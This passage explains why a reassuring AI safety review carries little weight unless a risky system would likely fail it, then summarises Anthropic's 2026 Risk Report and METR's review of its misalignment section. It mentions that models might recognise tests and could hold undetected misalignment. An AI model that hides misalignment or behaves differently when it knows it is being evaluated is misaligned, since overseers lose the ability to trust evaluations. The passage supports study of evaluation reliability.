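The last step matters because a reassuring result is informative only if a bad system would probably have failed the test. Suppose a safety review concludes "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk is low, and 80% of the time when it is high. That conclusion multiplies the odds that the risk is low by only about 1.2.

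The same problem affects assessments of the strongest models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that it had not noticed. It also listed reasons for doubt, including that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes. In October, the independent evaluation group METR assessed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

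Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. The reviewers agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. That reason weakens as models become more capable.
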